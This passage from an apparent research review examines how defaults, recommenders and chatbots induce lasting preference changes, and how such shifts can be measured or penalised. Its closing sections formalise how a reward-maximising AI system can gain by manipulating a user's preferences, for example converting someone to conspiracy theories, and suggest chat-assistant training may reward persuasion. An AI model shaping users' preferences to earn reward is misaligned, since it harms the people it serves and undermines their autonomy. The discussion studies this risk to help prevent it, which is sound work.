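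It is less clear what changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, people who accepted $10 for the two-week trial rated Bing's overall quality relative to Google's at −1.43 before the trial and about half a point higher afterward. The active-choice group did not repeat the ratings, so there is no comparison group for this rise. Of the people who chose to stay with Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Finding Bing better than expected suggests learning, while getting used to it could mean habit or a new liking for Bing.

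One part of the experiment supports the learning explanation. For a random half of the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Their ratings of Bing rose by 0.37 points less, so the change in opinion depended on how well Bing worked. Whether people learned about Bing or got used to it is the main question for detecting induced preferences, although Allcott and colleagues note that it barely affects their conclusions about the search market.

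### A recommender that remembers the push

A personalized app can change along with its user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For eight days in 2022, the platform boosted clips in which celebrities told people watching between 1 and 5 a.m. to go to bed, with at most one boosted clip per user. In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75 percent higher than in the control group during the campaign and still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week afterward.

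Luo and colleagues attribute most of this persistence to the recommender, which had learned from people's responses to the clips. After the campaign, it gave the boosted group more videos about games, anime and sports, which fans of celebrity content also tend to watch. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed did not include, stayed the same. But people in the boosted group played a larger share of the videos the recommender offered them. Luo and colleagues think it had become better at picking videos for them, though they can't rule out that people had come to like the platform more.

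The same study shows how a scaled estimate can mislead. About 18 percent of the boosted group saw a reminder clip, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Dividing the overall effect by this difference implies that seeing one clip of under thirty seconds raised late-night use by 93 percent. The clip is unlikely to have done this alone. The estimate also includes everything the recommender did in response.

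To avoid this problem, a tester should freeze personalization during the washout period, so that both groups see menus built by a rule that ignores everything they have ordered since the experiment began. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, took a similar precaution. They recruited 110 Spotify users who rarely listened to electronic music and had them listen to a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. They put the full playlists on YouTube, because Spotify's recommender might otherwise have learned from the study and kept suggesting electronic music.

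That study lasted twelve weeks, with four weeks before the recommendations and four weeks after, and it measured attitudes again at the end. Porcaro and colleagues conclude that diverse recommendations made people more open to electronic music. However, the study randomly assigned people to either varied mixes or mixes of a single style. Both groups heard electronic music, so the design can isolate the effect of variety but not the effect of listening.

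A feed algorithm can keep influencing users after it is turned off, through the accounts it led them to follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off. The change in their opinions may have lasted on its own, or those posts may have kept renewing it. Hiding the activists'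 accounts for a random half of users would help distinguish these explanations. In the dinner app, the equivalent of the followed accounts is a list of saved favorites.

### Four weeks with an AI companion

The largest of these trials with an AI assistant measured its main outcomes before any washout. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the difference fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet at the end, people who had talked to the warm versions were 5.8 points more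 inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

This trial randomized the system's manner, so the effect is an induced preference but not necessarily a behavior-first one. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned users in the same trial to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. This comes closer to testing behavior-first change because it varied what the users themselves did. Those who discussed personal topics were 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship.

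This trial does not show whether these differences lasted. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same question a month later. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the topic had a detectable effect on their answers. Because they had only one conversation, this result provides little evidence about withdrawal after twenty.

### Separating the explanations for persistence

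If the 8-point gap in the dinner example remains on a neutral menu, it could still come from liking, habit, learning or the trouble of switching. The tester can make a further change for a random half of each default group and see whether the gap is smaller among them.

| Explanation | Change for half of each group | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Give the same facts about both dishes, and a free portion of each | The gap shrinks |
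| Habit | Change the opening screen and the place of the dishes on it | The gap shrinks immediately |
| Switching costs | Save the spice level and side order for both dishes | The gap shrinks |
| Liking | Serve both dishes without names and ask how much people enjoyed each one | Users who had A as the default rate A higher |

Each change has a weakness. A free portion may make people like the dish as well as inform them about it. An unfamiliar screen may make people choose carelessly, which would shrink the gap whatever its cause. The tester should therefore check whether choices between two other dishes also become more random.

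The tester should measure liking directly, because a gap that survives the first three changes could be due to liking or to an explanation the tester hasn't thought of. People should rate the dish after eating it, with separate questions about how much they enjoyed it and how much they want it again, since one can rise while the other falls. In the companion trial, 23 percent of people came to like the chatbot less over time but miss it more when conversations ended.

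### How long to wait and how many users to recruit

If the washout is too short, the measurement will include temporary effects of the push. In the search experiment, Bing's share among people who had accepted the two-day offer fell from 100 to 66 percent in the first week, then to 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. Much of the early drop came from people who took a while to change a setting. A neutral menu prevents that delay, but not other temporary effects. For example, someone who has just eaten A for a month may want a break from it, which would look as if they had stopped liking it.

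Waiting too long is also a problem. If the effect fades as fast as the phone habits described earlier, which shrank to 0.64 of their size every three weeks, an 8-point gap would be 5.1 points after three weeks and 3.3 points after six. People also keep eating during the washout, and each new dinner can weaken or reinforce the original effect. The best plan is probably to measure at several dates, such as one, four and eight weeks after the push ends, and to name in advance the one that will decide the result. Repeated measurement also helps show whether the gap disappears within days, which would suggest it came from the push itself, or levels off, which would suggest something more durable.

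For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ between two groups, at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

users, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to choose A. For 58 and 50 percent, this is about 605. For a gap of 5.1 points it is about 1,500, and for 4 points about 2,440. A weak push is therefore expensive. If the default had moved dinners by 15 points instead of 30 and the effect per induced choice were the same, the later gap would be 4 points and the experiment would need four times as many users.

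Testing the explanations takes even more users. An experiment to test whether a new screen cuts the gap from 8 points to 4 must compare four groups, and it needs nearly 20,000 users for an 80 percent chance of detecting that 4-point change. With the original 2,000, the margin of error on the change would be almost 9 points either way.

Recording several choices per user reduces the number of users needed. If choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, recording ten dinners instead of one reduces the required sample from 605 users per group to about 225. The ten dinners should be close together, or the measurement period will add another month of exposure.

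The tester also has to plan for people who leave. In the invented example, suppose 50 users in the first group get so tired of A that they delete the app, and all of them would have chosen B. Among the 950 who remain, 61 percent choose A, so the gap grows from 8 points to 11 although nobody's taste has changed further. In the search experiment, Google users in some groups were more likely to finish than those in others, a difference Allcott and colleagues consider accidental. They found that the people who left had given the two search engines ratings similar to those given by the people who stayed.

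Finally, one user's treatment can affect another's choices. People who share an account should get the same default. Luo and colleagues point out that a recommender trained on all users' data can carry part of the effect to the control group, which would make the estimated difference too small.

### Asking people what they want

These experiments are slow and expensive, so a tester might use a questionnaire instead. If the answers are recorded before the push, the push can't have influenced them. Their usefulness then depends on how well they predict choices.

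*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset of 1,396 people. They first said how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong in it. But on average, they did not give more weight to the textual features the researchers chose to represent those qualities. Length, which the questionnaire never mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings.

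Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. This suggests that studies trying to detect induced preferences should ask "Do you want shorter answers?" rather than "How important is helpfulness?"

Even so, personal information improved predictions of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model for everyone, with no personal information, improved them by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues also estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. With about six conversations per person, an apparent change in one person's preferences would almost certainly be noise.

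The study recorded people's priorities only once, so it did not test whether stated preferences can reveal an induced change. A proper test would require asking both randomized groups the same concrete questions before the push and after the washout. Without a comparison group, it would be unclear whether the push caused a changed answer, just as it would be for a changed choice.

### Timing their choices

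People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Psychologists often describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for A or B builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a version with fixed thresholds in which

r_A − r_B = average choice / (2 × average response time)

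Here a choice is coded as 1 for A and −1 for B, and time is in the model's units. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and response times add information about how strong the preference is.

Decision times could help with an ambiguity in the dinner data. A rise from picking A six times in ten to eight times in ten can mean that the user's preference has become stronger or that they are choosing more consistently. In the drift-diffusion model, a stronger preference would make decisions take about 12 percent less time. If the user had the same preference but waited for more evidence before choosing, decisions would take about ten times as long for the same rise.

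Sun and colleagues tested whether response times help predict choices, using data from 42 people choosing between foods. Given 16 choices by a person outside its training data, their model correctly predicted 63.1 percent of that person's other choices without response times and 70.5 percent with them. This shows that timing helps to measure a preference, but the experiment did not test where the preference came from. A quick tap on A could reflect a long-standing liking for noodle salad, a liking acquired in April, or a habit that involves no liking. Practice with the app also makes people faster. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably, which seems especially likely when people order dinner while doing something else.

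### Asking whether they endorse the change

A tester could also tell users that they now choose A more often than in March and ask whether they are happy about it. The exit survey in the search experiment came close to this, and it separated people who wanted Bing from people who just hadn't got rid of it. But endorsement can't show where a preference came from, because someone can wholeheartedly endorse an induced preference or regret one they have had since childhood.

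The push itself, or being told about the change, may influence the answers users give afterward, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest. Researchers could avoid this by questioning users in advance, for example, by asking "If a month of A as the default made you like it more, would you mind?" The answers would show what users had been willing to accept before the push, though people may predict their reactions badly. Nobody appears to have tested whether questioning users before or after the push can distinguish induced from prior preferences.

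### Consent and its limits

These experiments try to change what people want, so they require more care than ordinary interface tests. The music, search and companion studies had approval from ethics committees and obtained participants' consent. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants throughout the month. Their results support that precaution. They estimate that for every 23 people assigned to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, that would be about 43 additional people.

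Consent is harder to obtain when knowing the purpose would change the result. Users who learn that the app is testing whether defaults alter their taste may resist the default or try to confirm the hypothesis. The search experiment's extension did not tell participants when it was reversing Bing's results. A reasonable compromise for the dinner app is to tell volunteers that the menu will vary and that this may affect what they order and enjoy, withhold the hypothesis, and explain everything at the end. Users should be able to leave the study at any time without losing the service.

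Volunteers are not typical users, however. Participants in the search experiment were younger, more educated and better paid than American adults overall. A platform can get a representative sample by experimenting on all its users, but then any mistake affects all of them. The sleep campaign was meant to help users, but it kept some of them up later for weeks. The platform had assigned it to a tenth of its registered users, which must have been at least 40 million people.

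Some behaviors, such as gambling, are too harmful to encourage in an experiment, even to test whether people acquire a taste for them. Researchers can instead offer help with stopping, such as a spending limit, to a random subset of gamblers and test whether their desire to gamble falls. This measures how a preference weakens when the behavior becomes rarer, which may differ from how the preference formed.

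## Models that estimate how preferences change

A randomized experiment takes months and measures only the effects of defaults that a company has tried on people. An engineer might instead use past choices to model how preferences change, then use the model to predict what a new default would do.

Such a model treats the user's preference as a hidden state that can change from one evening to the next. It needs one rule that links the preference to the evening's choice, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, and another for how the preference changes between evenings. In the simple model based on the stock of past dinners, economists wrote the second rule in advance. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) does the same for other psychological effects, such as mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. It recommends simulating each rule to check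 whether the results are plausible, since real users are unlikely to end up consuming a single type of content nearly all the time. By that standard, the stock model with d = 0.5 looks doubtful, because the user drifts to eating A 96 percent of the time. The alternative is to learn the second rule from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains.

### Learning the rule from choices

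*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate how preferences change. It describes each item by a vector, or list of numbers, and the user's preferences by another vector of the same length. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the item's value to the user. Suppose the noodle salad scores 1 for coldness and 0.5 for spiciness, and the user's preferences are 0.8 for coldness and 0.2 for spiciness. The salad's value is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the user comes to like cold food more, every cold dish gains value, including dishes the app has never offered.

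Carroll and colleagues also assume that the choice model is known. In their version, users pick items with logit probabilities, which extend the Bradley–Terry formula to menus of more than two items. They argue that without some such assumption, learning both what people want and how it changes seems too difficult.

They then train a neural network on records of menus and choices, without giving it users' true preferences. The network takes in a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model combines this distribution with the next menu to compute the probability that the user picks each item, and training adjusts the network to make the items users picked more likely.

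To predict the effect of a new recommender before deploying it, the engineer has it produce a menu, draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history, and repeats. The average over many runs estimates how users' preferences would change.

One extension comes close to estimating a prior preference by using a second network to infer, from a user's later choices, the preferences they probably started with. A third network then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning. This was the hardest of the tasks, and the estimates were somewhat less accurate. The simulation also varies only what the system shows, not what the person does.

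### Two baselines and a penalty

Carroll and colleagues compare each predicted shift with two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because people's preferences also change without interference. The second is the path the user's preferences would take under a recommender that picks content at random. They call the changes along this path natural preference shifts and use them to approximate how preferences would change without a recommender.

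The random baseline removes the recommender's influence but not the influence of the user's own behavior. A user given random dinner menus still eats something every night and may acquire a taste for it, which the method would count as natural. Random menus also depend on supply, so if most nearby restaurants sell pizza, most of the random menu will be pizza.

The distance from a baseline depends on the items the user chose:

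departure = (their value under the user's actual preferences) − (their value under the baseline preferences)

If an app turns someone into a pizza lover and then serves pizza, the pizza has a high value under the person's actual preferences and a low value under the baseline preferences, so the departure is large. Carroll and colleagues train the recommender to maximize engagement minus the weighted departures from two baselines, the person's initial and natural preferences. If each departure has a weight of one third, the result is the average value of the chosen items under the actual, initial and natural preferences. A recommender trained this way can still change what people want, but it gains less from doing so.

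The penalty applies to all departures, including those a user would welcome. Dynamic Reward MDPs are formal models in which a system can influence the person's reward function. They more directly address the separate question of which preferences a system should serve when those preferences conflict.

### Results with simulated users

Nobody can check an estimate against a real person's hidden preferences, so Carroll and colleagues simulated the users. They represented preferences as directions on a circle, with most users starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more consistently if their preferences were near 80 degrees, and especially near 270, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting preferences toward those directions. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten choices each and kept another 2,500 for testing.

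On those test histories, the network predicted the next preferences and choices almost as well as an ideal calculation that used the true rule of change. It also roughly reproduced how preferences would drift under a random recommender.

The researchers then trained recommenders that considered either only the next choice or the long run. The table gives the total value of the items users chose under each set of preferences, calculated with the true rule:

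| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its items had about zero value to users, judged by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty cut engagement by 30 percent, which the paper calls slight, but kept users much closer to both baselines.

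An engineer with real users would have only the learned model. In the simulation, this model correctly ranked the penalized long-run recommender above the unpenalized one, but it underestimated the unpenalized recommender's departure from the natural path and overestimated the penalized one's. For the unpenalized recommender, the true departure was 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58, and the model's estimate was 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53. For the penalized recommender, the true departure was 0.71 and the estimate was 1.54. The model could therefore help an engineer choose between two recommenders, but it would not reliably measure how much of a user's preference a recommender had induced.

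In this simulation, users' preferences responded to what they expected to see in future menus, not to what they chose. The results therefore concern induced preferences rather than behavior-first change.

### What the estimates depend on

Carroll and colleagues also tried a choice model that misstated how consistently users choose. The network still predicted preferences about as well as the ideal calculation, though larger errors in the choice model made its predictions worse. Worse choice models also predicted users' choices less well, so an engineer could compare several candidates by how well they predict choices in real data.

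This check can't catch every error because, according to the paper's appendix, different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. In the dinner example, a choice model with no term for the default would fit the choices in both months well by representing the 27 dinners in April as a surge in liking for A that partly faded in May.

The estimates also depend on which menus people saw in the past. In the urn example, only forced draws could show whether earlier draws changed later ones. The same problem arises if an engineer trains a network on menus that always offered both A and B, then uses it to predict what people will choose after a new app offers only A for two evenings. The training data don't show whether those two dinners would change tastes, so the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The data would show this if the old app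 had sometimes offered only A, for reasons unrelated to the user.

Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have used enough different recommenders to supply this variation. Their own simulated data was more favorable because the past recommenders picked menus at random, without regard to the user's choices. Half of the histories came from a recommender that closely resembled the random baseline. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method would work on logs from a personalized app. Randomized menus like those in the previous section would be a better input.

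### Evidence from real users

Nobody appears to have tested this estimator on real people, but *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption it replaces, that preferences stay fixed. Paid online participants read comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Two randomly assigned groups saw the same number of comics from each series, but in a different order. For one series, the groups' average ratings differed by 0.57 points (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.84), although the session lasted less than half an hour.

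The order must have caused this difference, but because participants in these two groups did not choose what to read, the difference is an effect of exposure. It could also be temporary, as when someone tires of a joke. The researchers picked comics partly because few people have strong opinions about them, so food preferences may be harder to change.

Other work with real data tracks behavior without separating its causes. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) fitted a model to people's interactions with books, and the model's estimates of their preferences changed as the mix of book categories changed. The estimates would change whether the cause was a recommender, a new job or earlier reading. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to study how hard it was for users to change their preferences. The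 analysis focused on users whose preferences had changed, and Rystrøm warns that the measure may not capture the difficulty of changing well.

Some researchers now use language models as simulated users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a recommender that offered only action and horror movies. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. But language models learn from text, including text about the effects of exposure, so these changes may reflect how people describe those effects more than how people respond to movies.

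### A fixed preference that looks as if it is changing

A real change in someone's choices does not always mean a change in preference. In preference discovery, for example, a user who has just moved to a new city might order something different every night in March and mostly dish A in May because it took a while to find out which dish they liked.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study the problem mathematically. A learner has a fixed reward for each option and finds out what the rewards are by trying things. A predictor sees the learner's choices, but not the rewards, and tries to infer them. The learner's regret is what they have lost by not always choosing the best option:

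regret after T choices = T × (reward of the best option) − (total reward so far)

The weaker of their two assumptions is that the learner's average regret per choice shrinks toward zero. The predictor can then guess that the learner's latest choice is the best option. These guesses repeat the learner's choices one step late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, they lose at most 1 more in total than the learner. If the learner's total regret after T choices never exceeds √T, the guesses' average loss is at most (1 + 10)/100 = 0.11 after 100 choices and about 0.01 after 10,000.

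The predictor can't recover the other rewards, however. Suppose the user orders A every night. The user has no regret whether A and B are equally good or A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Both cases produce the same records, so observing the user for longer wouldn't distinguish them.

This makes the result of little use for measuring an induced shift. In the original dinner example, the user would have preferred A in May with or without the default. The default changed only how strongly they preferred it.

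With a stronger assumption, the predictor can recover all the rewards, up to an arbitrary zero point. The assumption is that the learner chooses with logit probabilities based on their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true rewards fast enough. The learner then sometimes picks the less attractive dishes, and how often they do so shows how much less they like them. The predictor converts each dish's share of the choices into a score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average error in these scores shrinks toward zero if the learner keeps choosing every option often enough. The predictor also needs β, which describes how consistently the learner picks the option they think is better.

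Suppose a user picks A half the time during their first 30 dinners, while still learning, and 80 percent of the time after that. The true score difference is 1.39. After 60 dinners, the overall share of A is 65 percent, which gives an estimate of 0.62. After 300 dinners, the share is 77 percent and the estimate is 1.21.

A user who acquired a taste for A during the first month could leave the same record. The proof assumes that the true reward never changes, so the method cannot test whether it did. It would converge on the induced preference and treat it as one the user had always had.

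Changing the default could help distinguish discovering an existing taste from forming a new one. A learner whose average regret vanishes will eventually choose the best option nearly all the time, so making B the default in April would only delay the discovery of A. If dinners create tastes, the user might settle on B. But this would be weak evidence of a new taste if the user never tried A again, because they might have preferred A if they had.

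A recommender may still be learning what its users already like. Luo and colleagues interpret the late-night video campaign this way. They argue that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, that ordinary feedback was too weak to change its recommendations, and that the boosted clips then supplied the missing evidence. If they are right, an estimate of these users' preferences would jump during the campaign even though the preferences existed before it.

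Learning can also look like a change of goal. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fitted a model to the behavior of mice choosing between two options, where the more rewarding option changed from time to time. The model could switch between several reward functions, called intentions. At the start of each new block of trials, when the mice were performing poorly, the estimated probability of the "exploitation" intention fell and those of two exploratory intentions rose. The mice presumably wanted the same thing throughout and had to relearn where to get it.

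### Rewards that vary over time

Letting the reward change makes inverse reinforcement learning more flexible, but also more ambiguous. Someone who walks from home to the park may like the park or dislike being at home. If the reward can change at every step, so can the explanation. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, build on a formula that makes this precise:

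reward = log(probability of the action) + value of the current situation − discounted expected value of the next situation

Behavior determines only the first term. An analyst can choose almost any values for the situations at each time, and the formula will give a sequence of rewards that explains the behavior perfectly.

To narrow the possibilities, Shehab and colleagues look for the explanation with the fewest switches between rewards. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the record, extending each interval for as long as some single reward can explain all the behavior in it, and then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches.

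They tested the algorithm on an artificial agent in a five-by-five grid, whose reward switched five times in 50 steps. The results are averages over ten sets of rewards:

| Recorded runs of 50 steps | Switches found (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

With less data, the algorithm produced simpler explanations, so detecting few switches is weak evidence that preferences were stable. The amount of data is also unrealistic for people. All eight million runs came from an agent that switched at the same steps every time, but a person goes through each period only once. An analyst could combine many users' records, but only by assuming that their preferences changed on the same dates.

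Favoring few switches in the reward also suits sudden changes better than gradual ones, such as a habit that grows over a month. For gradual change, Shehab and colleagues offer another restriction, in which the reward combines a few fixed components, such as the appeal of home and of water, with weights that can vary.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks a changing reward by always giving new observations the same weight. For the user who went from 50 to 80 percent A after 30 dinners, a running estimate that gives each new dinner a weight of 0.1 would average about 79 percent after another 30 dinners, while the overall share of A would be 65 percent. But the running estimate would keep fluctuating by about nine percentage points even if the user's preference never changed again. The paper's analysis assumes that the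 reward jumps at random whatever the agent does, and the method has no way to attribute the changes it tracks to behavior.

A reward can seem to vary only because the model leaves something out, such as the changed recipe in the earlier example. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) gives the example of clinical care, where priorities change with the patient's condition. If the record includes that condition, a single reward that depends on it may explain all the treatment decisions.

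### Switches that follow from experience

Some models let past events influence when the reward switches, which brings them closer to identifying what causes the switch. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) assumes that an agent has a small set of rewards and trains a network to infer from the agent's history which reward is active at each step.

In one test, a simulated agent tried to reach a corner of a grid. Each barrier it hit raised its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90 percent. The model was not given the number of barriers hit, but the goal switches it inferred followed that number closely. It estimated the goals themselves less well. For the "abandon" goal, its average error was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for an older model in which switches depend only on the current goal. For the original goal, a model with a single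 fixed reward had a smaller error than either, at 2.06 compared with 2.40 and 2.51.

Sheng and colleagues programmed barriers to make the agent give up. In a record of real behavior, the network could learn just as well from an event that tended to precede a change without causing it. If the default and the warm weather both began in April, the network could use either one to predict the switch to A.

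Sheng and colleagues also applied their model to ten thirsty mice in a dark maze. With three intentions, which they identified as seeking water, returning home and exploring, it predicted unseen movements better than an earlier model that also used history. Predictions kept improving as they added intentions, up to six, the most they tried. They settled on three because the maze offered only two obvious goals, water and home, because the gains began to level off at four, and because three let them compare their results with those of the earlier model. Predictive accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how many different things an animal wants.

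The inferred switches often coincided with visits to the water port. A mouse might leave after drinking because it is less thirsty, which would be a change in what it wants. But the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so the mouse might still be thirsty and leave because it has learned that waiting is pointless. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some mice water before they entered the maze, which would make them less thirsty without teaching them anything about the port.

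## Deciding which preferences a system should serve

An engineer with a perfect estimate of an induced preference would still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose the April default made the user like dish A. The meal assistant could serve the new preference, try to undo it, or keep acting on the March preference. An induced preference is not necessarily worse than the one it replaced. People come to love the violin by practicing it, often after months of not wanting to, and few later wish their parents had let them quit. There is also no obvious reason to give the March preference priority, since earlier dinners probably helped form it.

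### A reward that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions, in which each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. The extended model, called a Dynamic Reward MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

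The best policy in an ordinary MDP is the one with the highest expected total reward. That definition isn't enough for a Dynamic Reward MDP, where a policy that is best by one reward function may be terrible by another. Making the cognitive state part of the world's state doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which reward function to use at each step.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first time costs 100 points. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later showing at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero and Bob's preferences at each moment score that moment's action, the total over H steps is

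−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The total is zero for two steps and positive for any longer horizon, so a system that maximizes it will convert Bob. Three steps of conspiracy theories total +100, but they are worth −300 by his original preferences.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the changed person can get a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person could, a system that maximizes reward as the person judges it at each moment will bring about the change once its planning horizon is long enough.

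The numbers alone don't establish that this influence is wrong, because they would also fit a child who hates the first violin lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Any reason for judging the violin lessons differently from the conspiracy theories has to come from outside the model.

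### Serving what people used to want

One remedy is to fit a reward model to people's initial preferences and never update it, so that the system gains nothing by making people easier to please. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers collected their data, the system will keep him one. If he loses interest by chance, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob will express the same preference that the system has been maintaining.

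Serving initial preferences can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

A milder kind of lock-in can occur when the assistant does keep learning, but slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users whose circumstances change steadily and who adapt their values to them. Each user's assistant keeps a running average of the user's past values and pulls the user toward it. Leaving out the influence of other people, the user's values trail the circumstances by

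(α + λ) / (λ × w) steps

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly its record updates, and w is how quickly the user adapts. With the paper's default values for λ and w (0.1 and 0.05), a user whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 doubles this to 40. Raising λ to 0.5 brings it back down to 24.

The model assumes that circumstances determine which values are best, so any delay in adapting counts as a loss. Its assistant also never pushes anyone toward something new. Faster updating would not protect Bob, because a system that tracked him closely would adopt his taste for conspiracy theories as soon as he acquired it.

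### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with later steps ignored | Permits influence that pays at once |
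| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, with preferences kept on their natural path | Often permits little except inaction |
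| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Real-time, final and myopic reward all adopt the person's preferences as they change, so they permit influence. Final reward permits the most. It would have the system convert Bob even if there were only one step, because it judges the outcome only by the converted Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chat assistants resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Myopic reward would not have the system convert Bob, because his first exposure loses 100 points, but it permits clickbait, which earns reward immediately and erodes the user's trust later. A longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates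 others.

Initial reward, natural shifts reward and privileged reward all evaluate the system by preferences it can't alter. They rule out changing people just to make them easier to satisfy, but allow changes that happen as a side effect, as with the reluctant poet.

The last two objectives in the table restrict influence directly. Constrained real-time reward requires preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. ParetoUD permits influence, but only if every reachable version of the person would rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version without being worse for another. The original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, so ParetoUD forbids them. It would also forbid the violin lessons, since the numbers are the same.

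Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either err toward unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, so they prove only that each failure is possible, not that it is common. But the failures occur even though the designer is assumed to know every reward function and how each action changes it, so better diagnostics alone would not remove the difficulty.

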